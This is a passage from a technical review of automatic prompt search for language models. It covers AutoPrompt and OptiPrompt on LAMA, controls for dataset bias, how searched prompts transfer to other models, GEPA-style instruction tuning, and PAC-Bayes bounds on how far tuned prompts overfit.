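Zhong and colleagues randomized the model instead of the labels, then searched for prompts in the usual way. In one control, they replaced all of BERT's learned weights with random numbers, so it could not contain any facts. In the other, they randomized only the token embeddings, which removed what the model had learned about individual words.

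"Factual Probing Is [MASK]" tests AutoPrompt alongside OptiPrompt, a method it introduces. OptiPrompt adjusts the prompt's embeddings directly instead of choosing tokens from the vocabulary, so the resulting vectors need not match any words. The table shows the percentage of LAMA facts that each method got right, averaged over the relations.

| Method | Trained BERT | Random embeddings | All weights random |
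|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPrompt | 42.2 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| OptiPrompt | 48.6 | 20.3 | 16.6 |

OptiPrompt thus got about one fact in six right with a random network, which contained no facts. In almost all of these cases, the prompt made the network give the relation's most common answer. For "languages spoken" it did slightly more, getting some English speakers and some French speakers right. When Zhong and colleagues trained the random network on the search set, it reached 21.0%, so the prompts had not captured all the useful information in that set.

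AutoPrompt's score of zero on a random network does not show that it avoids exploiting dataset artifacts, because searching for tokens may be too difficult on such a network. On the trained BERT, AutoPrompt was very good at finding common answers. For six relations, its string made BERT answer more than 95% of LAMA's questions with the most common answer in the search set. The string for "position held" was "explorers voting municipal → consecrated", and BERT answered "bishop" for every person. This scored 27.2%, compared with 8.0% for the handwritten template. The ban on proper nouns and correct answers did not prevent this, because "consecrated" is neither.

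Readable prompts can also skew a model's answers. BERT answered "bishop" 9.5% of the time with the handwritten template "X has the position of ___" and 50.9% of the time with a mined prompt that differed only in having "a" before the blank. "Bishop" was the correct answer 27.3% of the time.

Controls can also mislead in the other direction. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe scored 74.5% on a control task with random tags, although other tests in the paper had suggested that it was the most selective probe. *Probing via Prompting* questions the assumption that a model's activations cannot help with random labels. They might help, because each label depends only on the word, and a trained model's activations usually reveal which word it is. Using a network with only random weights avoids this problem but makes the search harder.

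### Easy and hard facts

To see where the searched prompts gained, Zhong and colleagues divided LAMA into easy and hard facts. A fact was easy if at least one of three models trained on the search set got it right: the Naive Bayes classifier, a BERT that started from random embeddings, or a BERT that started from entirely random weights. All other facts were hard. The table shows the percentage correct.

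| Facts | Handwritten | Mined | AutoPrompt | OptiPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (10,546) | 41.5 | 47.0 | 68.2 | 75.6 |
| Hard (23,493) | 24.3 | 25.6 | 26.7 | 33.0 |
| All (34,039) | 31.1 | 34.1 | 42.2 | 48.6 |

AutoPrompt beat the handwritten templates by 26.7 points on easy facts and 2.4 points on hard ones. In numbers of facts:

- **Easy:** 0.267 × 10,546 ≈ 2,816
- **Hard:** 0.024 × 23,493 ≈ 564

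So roughly five sixths of the gain was on facts that models could also get right from the search set alone. This figure is approximate because the paper averages its percentages over relations, so a relation with 225 facts counts as much as one with 996. Adding up the gains relation by relation gives about 3,340 easy facts and 770 hard ones, so 81% were easy.

The pattern is starker in individual relations. For the position a sports player plays, AutoPrompt got all 397 easy facts right and none of the 555 hard ones, because its string nearly always produced "midfielder". For musical genre, where the usual answer was "jazz", it got 96.1% of the easy facts and 0.3% of the hard ones. On the two relations about capitals, where no answer is common enough to be worth guessing, AutoPrompt scored 58.0% and the handwritten templates scored 68.0%.

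About two fifths of AutoPrompt's gain on hard facts came from one relation, country of citizenship. With the handwritten template, "X is ___ citizen", BERT got every question wrong. In one example it filled the blank with "Danish", which fits the sentence, but the correct answer in LAMA was the name of a country. Petroni and colleagues had this kind of failure in mind when they called their scores a lower bound. A readable mined prompt, "X is a citizen of ___", fixed most of the problem, scoring 41.5% against 45.8% for AutoPrompt's unreadable string.

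The split has limits, several of which Zhong and colleagues point out, and it can't show how BERT arrived at any particular answer. BERT can get an easy fact right without guessing. The handwritten templates had no access to the search set and still got 41.5% of the easy facts right, and BERT may well know that BMW makes the BMW E9. A better classifier might also predict some of the hard facts from the search set.

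OptiPrompt's results also count against the view that tuned prompts only learn to guess. It beat AutoPrompt by 7.4 points on easy facts and 6.3 on hard ones, and Zhong and colleagues concluded that it was better both at learning from the search set and at drawing facts out of BERT. OptiPrompt correctly gave Oslo as the place where the Norwegian politician Francis Hagerup worked. AutoPrompt gave Copenhagen, and it also placed Snowdon, a mountain in Wales, in Antarctica. For Hagerup, the mined prompt gave London, the most common answer in the search set.

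### Prompts that favour certain answers

Another way to find out what a prompt contributes is to hide the subject. If BERT completes "___ was born in ___", any preference for one city over another must come from the prompt and the model's general biases. *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (Cao, Lin and colleagues, 2021) tested this with BERT-large on handwritten, mined and searched prompts. In more than half of the relations, the answers with and without a subject had a correlation above 0.6.

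They then measured how far each kind of prompt's preferences were from LAMA's distribution of answers. The handwritten templates were furthest away and scored 30.4%, while AutoPrompt's strings were closest and scored 40.4%. Three kinds of prompt are too few to establish that closer prompts score higher, but individual cases support it. For the city where a person worked, the template "X used to work in ___" scored 11.0%. The mined prompt "X was born in ___" scored 40.3% even though it describes a birthplace, and its preferences were much closer to the answers in the dataset.

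Cao and colleagues also built WIKI-UNI, a dataset with the same 41 relations in which every answer to a given relation is equally common. With the handwritten templates, BERT-large's score fell from 30.4% on LAMA to 16.5%. Its five most frequent predictions for a relation covered 52% of the questions on average, although the five most frequent correct answers covered only 8%. Some of the drop probably also comes from the greater weight WIKI-UNI gives to rare answers, because Petroni and colleagues had found that BERT did better on objects that appeared more often in its training data.

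Xu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!*, tried to remove the preference itself. They ran BERT once with the subject and once with the subject hidden, and subtracted the second result from the first:

v_corrected = v(prompt with subject) − v(prompt without subject)

Each v is the list of numbers from which BERT calculates the probabilities for the blank. For example, when the template about religion had no subject, BERT gave "Christian" a probability of about 90%. It also predicted "Christian" for Albanians, but after the subtraction it predicted "Muslim".

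The next table shows BERT-base's scores. The LAMA scores differ from those above because Xu and colleagues allowed only answers of the right type, such as cities for a birthplace.

| Prompts | LAMA | LAMA, corrected | WIKI-UNI | WIKI-UNI, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 37.1 | 32.4 | 20.0 | 24.2 |
| AutoPrompt | 43.9 | 33.4 | 20.6 | 24.7 |
| OptiPrompt | 49.7 | 34.1 | 23.1 | 25.7 |

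The correction cut AutoPrompt's lead on LAMA from 6.8 points to 1.0. On WIKI-UNI, the lead was only 0.6 points before the correction. OptiPrompt kept a larger lead on some models, including BERT-large, where it still beat the handwritten templates by 6.4 points on LAMA after the correction.

Even the uncorrected lead of 6.8 points is smaller than the 11.1 points Zhong and colleagues measured without limiting the type of answer. This suggests that part of AutoPrompt's lead came from its strings indicating the type of answer, such as a country rather than an adjective. The type is a real feature of the task, and a prompt should supply it, but it isn't knowledge of a particular fact.

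Subtracting a prompt's bias can penalise a correct answer, since the answer the prompt favours is sometimes right. Xu and colleagues defended the correction by showing that it improved scores on LAMA once they removed the questions whose answers the prompt favoured. That comparison is skewed in the correction's favour because it excludes the questions that the correction is most likely to make the model answer wrongly. The gains on WIKI-UNI are better evidence, because its answers are evenly distributed and no questions had to be removed. The same correction also raised Llama 2 7B's score on WIKI-UNI with handwritten templates from 27.5% to 31.9%, so the problem is not confined to BERT.

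### Averaging over wordings

Even without a search, a prompt's wording can greatly change the result. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Can Prompt Probe Pretrained Language Models?*, gave BERT-large several templates with the same meaning for each relation. For "languages spoken", its score ranged from 3.9% to 65.4% depending on the template. Its answers could also change with the name used for the subject, as when it gave Washington as the capital of "the U.S." but Chicago as the capital of "America".

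They explain this with a causal diagram. The way people usually phrase things shapes both the text a model learned from and the prompts that researchers write. A model can therefore score well because a prompt happens to resemble its training text, which makes it hard to compare models by their scores. Their remedy is to average over wordings:

P(E | do(M = m), R = r) = Σ P(p, x) · P(E | m, r, p, x)

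E is the test result, m is the model, and r is the relation. The sum runs over prompts p and ways x of naming the subject and object. The "do" means the formula estimates the effect of choosing the model, with the influence of any particular wording averaged out. Cao and colleagues gave all wordings equal weight, so in practice this is an ordinary average over a sample of wordings.

One test ranked eight models on 1,000 random selections of 20 relations. The most frequent ranking came up in only 5.5% of the runs with one random wording each time, in 25.5% with LAMA's own wording, and in 68.5% with averaging.

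Averaging over prompts makes comparisons steadier, but it doesn't show how much a model can recall with the best prompt, which AutoPrompt was meant to measure. The analysis also leaves out tuned prompts. Averaging over many AutoPrompt strings would probably not fix their bias, since each search on the same facts would tend to favour the same common answers.

### Broader tests and newer models

LAMA's restriction to one-token answers favours well-known places and people. Kalo and Fichtel (2022) built *KAMEL*, a dataset covering 234 relations, with answers of any length, numerical answers, and questions that have several correct answers. They put ten solved examples of the same relation before each question instead of searching for a prompt. They scored each model by F1, which combines the share of its answers that are correct with the share of correct answers that it gives.

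OPT-13b, a left-to-right model with 13 billion parameters, scored 52.9% on LAMA, higher than BERT with any of the tuned prompts. It scored 17.6% on KAMEL and 24.0% on the 40 relations that KAMEL shares with LAMA. Its guesses for people's birth years were off by 59 years on average.

KAMEL is a broader dataset, but some answers are still common. Always giving the most frequent answer in its training set scores 9.7%, over half of OPT-13b's score. OPT-13b scored highest on animal breed, at 93.0%, because most of the animals are racehorses and nearly all of those are Thoroughbreds. The solved examples may also reveal which answers are common. In 2021 experiments with BERT, Cao and colleagues found that such examples mainly helped the model recognize the type of answer and did little to help it choose the right one within that type.

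Some researchers have recently looked for knowledge in the internal activations of larger models, where they face the same problem that Hewitt and Liang studied. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying models' inner workings, still presents control tasks and selectivity as the baseline for judging a probe.

Researchers now also adapt controls to the clue they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning will work when transplanted. Activations from earlier steps succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting the step, much as AutoPrompt did well by producing "bishop". One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the labels among activations from the same step. The real probes beat these controls in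 all 50 cases, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

*Masked by Consensus* (2026) trains probes to predict whether a model will answer questions correctly, including questions that test factual recall. Some probes use the model's own activations, while others, as a control, use a different model's activations for the same question. If both kinds do equally well, the signal may come from the question itself, such as how obscure it is, rather than from information specific to the first model.

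Another check is to test on a different dataset. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) trained probes for Llama 3.1 8B on simple true and false statements, then tested them on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. These probes generally did better than probes trained on MMLU itself. Their success cannot come from patterns learned from MMLU's answers, because they were not trained on those answers.

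## AutoPrompt strings moved to another dataset or another model

AutoPrompt's strings raised BERT's score on LAMA partly by favouring common answers. Two research groups have tested such strings, one on a different dataset and the other on a different model. Scores fell sharply in both cases, though how bad the fall looks depends a good deal on what the new scores are compared with.

### From one inference dataset to another

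Ishibashi, Bollegala and colleagues (2023) returned to natural language inference in *Evaluating the Robustness of Discrete Prompts*, using RoBERTa-large and two datasets, MultiNLI and CommitmentBank. They drew four random samples of 200 examples from each dataset and searched for a ten-token string on each sample. They also used the search to select the words that stand for each label. In the CommitmentBank runs, the words for entailment were mostly years, such as 1890.

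The table gives the average accuracy in percent. It also includes a second method, which trains the model using a handwritten prompt.

| Method | Search or training data | On CommitmentBank | On MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPrompt | CommitmentBank | 68.3 | 36.1 |
| AutoPrompt | MultiNLI | 42.9 | 37.7 |
| Training with a handwritten prompt | CommitmentBank | 95.1 | 43.4 |
| Training with a handwritten prompt | MultiNLI | 43.8 | 65.5 |

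Guessing gives about 33% on MultiNLI, so the CommitmentBank strings barely beat chance there. Ishibashi and colleagues concluded that AutoPrompt's strings generalize poorly across datasets. But strings searched on MultiNLI reached only 37.7%, 1.6 points more than the CommitmentBank strings. Most of the 32-point fall therefore reflects AutoPrompt's poor performance on MultiNLI with 200 examples, whichever dataset the strings were searched on.

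Transfer in the opposite direction is an even weaker test, because the strings score only 37.7% on the dataset they were searched on, which leaves little room for accuracy to fall. On CommitmentBank they scored higher, at 42.9%. The paper lists a degradation of 0.12 for this row, but that figure cannot be a loss from the original accuracy. Whether 42.9% is better than guessing depends on how CommitmentBank's labels are distributed, which the paper does not report.

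The handwritten prompt's much better results are not directly comparable with AutoPrompt's, because Ishibashi and colleagues trained the whole model with the handwritten prompt, whereas AutoPrompt leaves the model unchanged. The handwritten prompt was only a question mark, a vertical bar and a comma. With all three deleted, the trained model still scored 94.6% on CommitmentBank, so nearly all of its accuracy came from the training. This model also fell to 43.4% on MultiNLI, 22 points below a model trained on that dataset, so poor transfer between these datasets is not unique to searched strings.

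Another experiment suggests that neither method taught the model to compare the two sentences reliably. Two annotators edited hypotheses to turn entailment into contradiction, or the reverse, and left the premises unchanged. On CommitmentBank examples, this cut the trained model's accuracy from 95.5% to 41.8% and AutoPrompt's from 54.5% to 42.3%. The sample was small, with 100 pairs across both datasets.

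Ishibashi and colleagues also tested the strings by shuffling and deleting tokens. Shuffling lowered AutoPrompt's accuracy on CommitmentBank from 68.3% to 54.2%, and accuracy fell further the more the order changed. The trained model's accuracy fell by only 2.4 points, which is unsurprising because its prompt is just three punctuation marks. Deleting a single token from the AutoPrompt strings lowered accuracy by 3 to 9 points, depending on the token's position, and deleting the last seven lowered it to 51.3%. Ishibashi and colleagues describe the strings as highly sensitive to deletion in their abstract but relatively robust to it in their conclusion, and the single-token results fall somewhere between the two descriptions.

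### From one model to fourteen others

In *Can Discrete Information Extraction Prompts Generalize Across Language Models?*, Rakotonirina, Dessì and colleagues (2023) kept the task the same but changed the model. They ran AutoPrompt on 15 models and tried each model's five-token strings on the others. The models included masked models such as BERT, left-to-right models such as GPT-2, and the BART and T5 families, which process one text and generate another.

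The task was LAMA, restricted to 25,358 facts whose answers were in every model's vocabulary, so the scores are not directly comparable with those in the previous section. Always giving the most common answer for each relation got 26.91% of these facts right. The table shows the percentage correct for seven of the models and the average for all 15. The last column shows the results of a search that used two models.

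| Model tested | Handwritten templates | Strings searched on that model | Strings from BERT-base | Strings from BERT-base and T5-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 34.82 | 50.09 | 50.09 | 41.13 |
| BERT-large | 35.81 | 49.52 | 47.01 | 40.51 |
| RoBERTa-base | 26.36 | 39.63 | 32.31 | 36.01 |
| GPT-2 | 7.23 | 11.36 | 4.70 | 10.19 |
| GPT-2 XL | 16.98 | 15.42 | 18.34 | 19.74 |
| BART-base | 22.95 | 39.63 | 28.98 | 34.57 |
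| T5-large | 28.21 | 42.00 | 32.32 | 44.51 |
| Average of 15 | 22.00 | 32.62 | 26.87 | 29.48 |

Strings searched on BERT-base worked almost as well on BERT-large. They scored 7 points lower on RoBERTa-base than strings searched on that model, and they did worse than the handwritten templates on GPT-2. Their overall average of 26.87% is no better than always giving the most common answer.

That benchmark is a little harsh, because the guesses were based on the most common answers in the test set itself. The strings also beat the handwritten templates by almost 5 points on average, so something useful in them transferred to other models. It may have been partly a preference for common answers, like the one that made BERT answer "bishop" for everyone, but the averages alone can't show whether it was.

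Rakotonirina and colleagues repeated the test on a harder version of LAMA that leaves out facts a model could guess from the subject's name, such as the maker of a car when the car's name includes it. Strings found using BERT-base scored 39.80% on that model and averaged 19.90% over all 15 models. This version of LAMA does not exclude facts just because their answers are common.

Some of the low scores come from a weak search, not from poor transfer. On GPT-2 XL, the strings found on BERT-base beat those found on GPT-2 XL itself. Comparing their score on GPT-2 XL with their score on BERT-base would have made the result look like a 32-point loss from transfer.

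Searched strings transferred much better than OptiPrompt's tuned embeddings. Embeddings tuned on BERT-base scored 48.25% on that model, but only 2.27% on RoBERTa-base and 0.01% on GPT-2. There is no reason to expect the same position in the embedding space to mean the same thing in two models, while a string at least gives both models the same text.

### Searching with two models

AutoPrompt normally uses the same model to shortlist replacement tokens and to choose among them. Rakotonirina and colleagues tried using one model to shortlist tokens and another to choose among them. A token that exploits a quirk of the first model may be shortlisted, but it should lose to other candidates unless it also improves the second model's predictions.

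When BERT-base generated the candidates and T5-large selected among them, the average rose from 26.87% to 29.48%. Those averages include the two models used in the search. On the other 13 models, which took no part in either search, strings found on BERT-base alone average 24.7%, and those from the two-model search average 27.4%. On BERT-base itself, the two-model search lowered the score by 9 points.

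On T5-large, the new strings even scored higher (44.51%) than T5-large's own strings (42.00%). A second model can therefore help by supplying better candidates as well as by filtering out quirks.

The average depends heavily on which models are paired. With T5-large proposing and GPT-2 medium choosing, it was 15.98%, below the roughly 19% that either model's strings achieved alone. With BERT-base proposing and GPT-2 medium choosing, it was 26.99%, almost the same as for BERT-base alone. Rakotonirina and colleagues suggest that the proposing model has more influence on the result, since the other can only choose from what it receives. They selected the pairs by how well each model did with its own strings, not by the transfer results.

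Wallace and colleagues had also used two models to search for inference triggers, but they averaged the models' gradients instead of giving each model a separate step. Their models, ESIM and DA, were trained for the task on the same dataset, whereas BERT-base and T5-large have different training data.

### What distinguishes the strings that transfer

Rakotonirina and colleagues expected transferable strings to contain more real English words. AutoPrompt can join word fragments into sequences such as "slalomgraphers", which another model may split into different tokens, so that it receives a different sequence from the one the search optimized. The researchers also expected transferable strings to depend less on word order, because sensitivity to order might be specific to one model.

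The next table compares the six searches. Its last column shows how much of the accuracy remained after shuffling, measured on the model used to propose the tokens.

| Search | Average on 15 models (%) | Real words (%) | Accuracy kept after shuffling (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 26.87 | 81.7 | 23.0 |
| GPT-2 medium | 18.94 | 68.8 | 32.4 |
| T5-large | 18.88 | 71.9 | 36.0 |
| BERT-base, then T5-large | 29.48 | 86.0 | 27.9 |
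| BERT-base, then GPT-2 medium | 26.99 | 88.6 | 24.5 |
| T5-large, then GPT-2 medium | 15.98 | 73.3 | 35.8 |

The strings that transferred best contained more real words than BERT-base's strings and kept more of their accuracy after shuffling. But the strings with the most real words transferred no better than BERT-base's. The evidence linking transfer to word order is weaker still. The difference between 23.0% and 27.9% is smaller than the variation between shuffles, and the three searches whose strings kept the most accuracy after shuffling produced the strings that transferred worst.

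Contrary to a third expectation, the strings from BERT-base and T5-large together were less similar in meaning to the handwritten templates than the strings from BERT-base alone. However, across the six searches, similarity to the templates had a correlation above 0.9 with how well the strings worked on the model that proposed them.

Removing single tokens showed that the strings found with BERT-base alone relied heavily on their last token, more than the strings from the two-model search did. For the place where someone died, the search with BERT-base alone produced "lland flees exilelessly downtown", while the search with both models produced "teaches modelling frescoes downtown in". The final "in" could help any model predict a place. Melamed and colleagues tested 17 open models and found that a single token, often a punctuation mark, had an outsized influence in ordinary prompts too.

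Six searches are too few to identify a cause from these patterns, and Rakotonirina and colleagues do not claim one. A better test would change one property of the strings and keep the rest of the search the same.

### Whether readable strings carry further

In *iPrompt*, Singh, Morris and colleagues (2022) compared AutoPrompt with a search that produces readable prompts. This search gives the model GPT-J examples of a task and has it write possible instructions. It keeps the instructions that work best as prompts, cuts each off at a random point and has GPT-J write new endings, repeating this until the results stop improving. The researchers then tried the prompts on the much larger GPT-3.

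The table shows accuracy at judging whether a text is positive or negative, averaged across the paper's results for four datasets.

| Prompt | GPT-J (%) | GPT-3 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6 | 54.6 |
| Written by people | 52.6 | 72.1 |
| AutoPrompt, searched on GPT-J | 77.6 | 54.5 |
| iPrompt, searched on GPT-J | 84.7 | 75.9 |

On GPT-J, AutoPrompt's strings raised accuracy by 21 points over using no prompt. On GPT-3, that gain disappeared, while iPrompt's prompts still added 21 points. IMDB's film reviews give the fairest comparison, because the two methods did about equally well on GPT-J, with 86.7% for AutoPrompt and 87.9% for iPrompt. On GPT-3, AutoPrompt scored 70.0% and iPrompt scored 86.6%.

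These results support the idea that readable prompts transfer better, but readability was not the only difference between iPrompt and AutoPrompt. iPrompt's candidates came from a model that had just processed examples of the task, so they often described the task. On simple arithmetic tasks, AutoPrompt's strings still helped GPT-3, which scored 40.8% with them, 28.4% without a prompt and 62.1% with iPrompt's prompts. AutoPrompt's strings for adding two numbers and for squaring a number were hard to read, but they contained words that fit the task ("Returns Adding together" and "ApplySquare").

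Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, isolated fluency more cleanly. Their search adjusts a set of embeddings but calculates each gradient at the nearest real tokens. They ran it on GPT-2 Large with and without a small penalty for improbable text:

total loss = (1 − λ) · task loss + λ · fluency loss

Here λ was 0.003 with the penalty and 0 without it. They then tested the strings on four larger models, using sentences from film reviews. The table gives the percentage correct, with standard errors.

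| Model tested | Template only | Without fluency penalty | With fluency penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 73.85 | 77.8 ± 3.45 | 79.72 ± 3.26 |
| T5-LM-XL | 52.75 | 61.12 ± 2.94 | 63.30 ± 2.30 |
| OPT-2.7B | 72.48 | 76.93 ± 1.29 | 77.18 ± 3.82 |
| OPT-6.7B | 58.72 | 71.72 ± 3.16 | 72.39 ± 1.82 |

The fluency penalty helped on all four models, but only by 0.3 to 2.2 points, well within the uncertainty. Wen and colleagues present this as better transfer, but the evidence for that is weak. The penalty was mild, and the strings were still not coherent English, so a stronger penalty might have had a larger effect. Strings found without the penalty also transferred quite well, adding 13 points on OPT-6.7B.

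Other unreadable strings have transferred well too. *RLPrompt* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) trained a small network to choose tokens, rewarding it when the resulting string worked. The reward included a large bonus for classifying an example correctly, because a string could otherwise earn a high score by pushing every input towards one label. In one test on film reviews, two-token strings found on GPT-2 medium reached 90.5% accuracy on RoBERTa-large, compared with 90.7% for strings found on RoBERTa-large itself. Strings found on RoBERTa-large transferred less well to GPT-2 large, reaching 78.8%, compared with 88.1% for strings found on GPT-2 large itself.

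Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, searched for strings that would make Vicuna-7B respond as it did to an ordinary instruction. They gave 100 of these strings to other models and had GPT-4 rate from 1 to 3 how well each answer fit the original instruction. The top rating went to 75 answers from Gemini Pro, 62 from GPT-4 and 36 from Claude 3 Haiku, compared with 71 from Vicuna-7B.

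These strings had an advantage because each search began with GPT-4's guess at the instruction. One string for naming two ways to aerate soil still contained "aerate soil", which may be enough for another model to answer correctly. But the odd-looking tokens also mattered on the models used for the searches, where replacing a token with an "unknown" marker generally changed the output more than it did in ordinary prompts.

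*Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) offers more evidence that unreadable strings can preserve useful content. Three Llama and Gemma models trained on unreadable versions of instructions, found by search, won 47% to 52% of comparisons with models trained on the original instructions. The paper attributes this to the models filtering out irrelevant tokens and inferring the meaning from the rest.

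The studies disagree about whether strings transfer better from small models to large ones or the reverse. Rakotonirina and colleagues found that strings from larger models tended to lose more accuracy on other models, with a correlation of 0.6. Deng and colleagues also had more success moving strings from small models to large ones. In *Prompts have evil twins*, however, strings found on larger Pythia models transferred very well to smaller ones, while those from smaller models did worse on larger ones. The results may differ because this last study measured how closely a string's output matched that of an ordinary instruction, rather than task accuracy.

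Later tests on current models used readable instructions, which do not always transfer either. In *No Loss, No Gain* (2025), an instruction tuned on DeepSeek-V3 raised its accuracy on a geometry task from 62.5% to 97.0%, but raised Llama-3.3-70B's only from 72.5% to 75.5%. *APO-DD* (2026) reports that some prompts that helped Qwen3.5-9B separate interleaved conversations made Gemma-4-12B perform worse than it did with the starting prompt. For chess puzzles, *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) found significant gains for Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro from prompts tuned on other models, but the benefit depended on which model the prompt was tuned on and which model used it.

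## Automatically tuned instructions for current language models

Most prompt-tuning tools now have a language model write the candidate instructions. The model receives the current instruction and a record of where it failed, then writes a new version. The tool keeps the version that scores best. This method doesn't require gradients, so it works on closed models, and the resulting instructions are readable. But it still searches for the highest score on a limited set of examples, so it can fail in the same ways as a search over tokens.

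Readable prompts can also be strange. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts*, Battle and Gollapudi (2024) had three open models tune their own prompts for school mathematics problems. Llama 2 70B's best prompt from a run with 50 questions framed the task as a Star Trek mission and began the answer as a captain's log entry. With this prompt, the model answered 66% of the tuning questions and 52% of 50 others correctly. The difference of seven questions could be chance. They didn't test the same prompt without its theme, so it is unclear whether Star Trek helped.

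The number of tuning questions seems to have mattered more. Averaged over the three models, accuracy was 17 points higher on the tuning questions than on the others when there were 10 of each, and about the same on both when there were 100 of each.

### How GEPA rewrites an instruction

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe an optimizer that can tune several prompts in one system. One of their systems answers questions that need facts from more than one document. After it has found and summarized the first documents, one of its prompts asks the model to write a second search query. The search for better prompts goes like this:

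1. Divide the labelled examples into a feedback set, which supplies failures to learn from, and a validation set, which supplies only scores.
2. Score the starting prompts on the validation set.
3. Choose a candidate from the pool and run it on a small batch from the feedback set. Record the model's reasoning and outputs, the scores, and any comments from the scoring program, such as an error message.
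4. Give a language model this record and one of the current prompts, and have it write a revised prompt.
5. Run the revised version on the same batch. If it scores higher than before, add it to the pool and score it on the whole validation set.
6. Repeat until the budget runs out, then return the candidate with the highest average on the validation set.

If step 3 always chooses the highest scorer, the search tends to get stuck. GEPA instead keeps any candidate that has the best score on at least one validation example, unless another candidate makes it redundant. Suppose candidate A gets examples 1, 2 and 3 right, B gets only example 4 right, and C gets 1 and 2 right. A makes C redundant, but B stays because it is the only one that solves example 4. The algorithm then picks A three-quarters of the time and B one-quarter of the time. On four benchmarks with Qwen3 8B, this rule gave an average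 gain of 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always revising the highest scorer.

The starting prompt for the second search query was a single line. The tuned version is a long set of mostly general instructions, such as not to paraphrase the original question. It also includes the sample query "Madeira archipelago population in 2011", which presumably comes from one of the feedback examples.

Across six benchmarks, GEPA raised Qwen3 8B's average score on fresh test questions from 45.2 to 54.9 and GPT-4.1 Mini's from 53.0 to 65.2. But a variant of GEPA that merges prompts lowered Qwen3 8B's score on an instruction-following benchmark from 36.9 to 28.2, so a search can select a prompt that is much worse than the one it started from.

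Prompts tuned on Qwen3 8B also raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts tuned on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. Just over half of the 9.0-point gain came from one benchmark, HotpotQA. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) reports less success with GEPA prompts tuned using DeepSeek-V3.2, which rarely performed best on other models. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, handwritten prompts beat them on both benchmarks.

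### How much luck could inflate a score

A counting argument puts an upper limit on how far a search can mislead. Take one string, chosen before anyone looks at the examples. By a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that its accuracy on n random examples exceeds its true accuracy by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). If the search can choose among N strings, the chance that at least one of them gets that lucky is at most N times as large. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for ε gives:

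ε = √[ (ln N + ln(1/0.05)) / 2n ]

For strings of five tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, ln N is 5 × ln 50,000 = 54.1, and ln(1/0.05) is 3.0. With 200 examples, the limit is therefore √(57.1/400) = 0.38. It holds for all the strings at once, so it applies to the selected string however the search found it.

| Examples | Largest gap, any five-token string | Largest gap, string costing 20 nats |
|---|---|---|
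| 200 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| 1,000 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

A string that gets 90% of 200 search examples right might therefore have a true accuracy of only 52%, but the argument doesn't show that it does. It treats every possible string as a separate chance to score well by luck, even though many strings have nearly the same effect on a model's answers and a real search tries only a tiny fraction of them.

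The last column uses a prior, the probability P(t) that a language model assigns to each string t before anyone sees the examples. Each string now gets a share of the 5% risk proportional to its probability, instead of an equal share. The term ln N then becomes −ln P(t), measured in units called nats. If all tokens are equally likely, each one adds 10.8 nats to this term. In a fluent phrase, a token with a probability of about 1 in 55 adds 4 nats, so five of them add 20.

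The limit is tighter for fluent strings because there are fewer of them, so fewer can succeed by luck. This argument doesn't depend on what the strings mean. The tradeoff is that the limit is looser for strings to which the language model assigns very low probability.

Even a fluent instruction can be too long for this argument to help. At 2 nats per token, an instruction of 300 tokens takes 600 nats, and the limit for 200 examples is 1.2, which is uninformative because accuracy can't be off by more than 1. Counting only the prompts that reach the validation set gives a more informative limit. For 20 prompts fixed in advance and 100 validation examples, it is 0.17. GEPA's prompts are not fixed in advance, because earlier validation scores influence which ones it revises, so this figure is only a rough guide.

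### Limits calculated for real prompts

Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, applied this reasoning to CLIP, a model that matches images with text. To classify an image, CLIP compares it with a short prompt for each class. The researchers built such prompts one token at a time, each time adding the token that most reduced errors on the search images. They then calculated a limit using PAC-Bayes theory, a more general version of the argument with a prior:

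true error ≤ search error + √[ (−ln P(t) + ln(n/δ) + 2) / (2n − 1) ]

Here δ is the accepted risk that the limit does not hold, and P(t) comes from the language model LLaMA-7B. The table shows error rates and limits in percent.

| Dataset and prompts | Search error | Test error | Limit from counting | Limit with prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, searched | 2.3 | 2.8 | 12.8 | 6.3 |
| CIFAR-100, searched | 14.2 | 18.0 | 47.1 | 26.6 |
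| ImageNet, handwritten | 24.3 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 31.9 |
| CIFAR-10, searched on 20 images per class | 2.0 | 13.8 | 167.5 | 63.4 |

The ImageNet limit is about 6 points above the actual test error, which is very close for a guarantee of this kind. Akinwande and colleagues also randomly changed some of CIFAR-10's labels before the search. Accuracy on the search images and the test images fell together, so these short prompts could not memorize the wrong labels.

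The last row shows real overfitting. With 200 images in total, the error was almost 12 points higher on the test images than on the search images. A simple classifier trained on CLIP's internal features of the same 200 images made no errors on them and had an error of only 3.8% on the test images, although its guaranteed error limit was a useless 259%. The classifier did better despite its worse guarantee, so these limits are a poor way to predict which of two methods will generalize.

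Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, tried to get useful upper limits on error from 150 to 300 examples. To detect hate speech, they tuned a question for Gemini 2.0 Flash to ask about online comments. Their prior was a language model first given a sentence describing the task, which makes relevant questions more probable, so those questions take fewer nats to encode. When they searched for the lowest limit, they found "Is this hate speech?", which takes 17.4 nats. Its error was 13.1% on the search examples and 11.2% on the test examples, and its limit was 46.8%.

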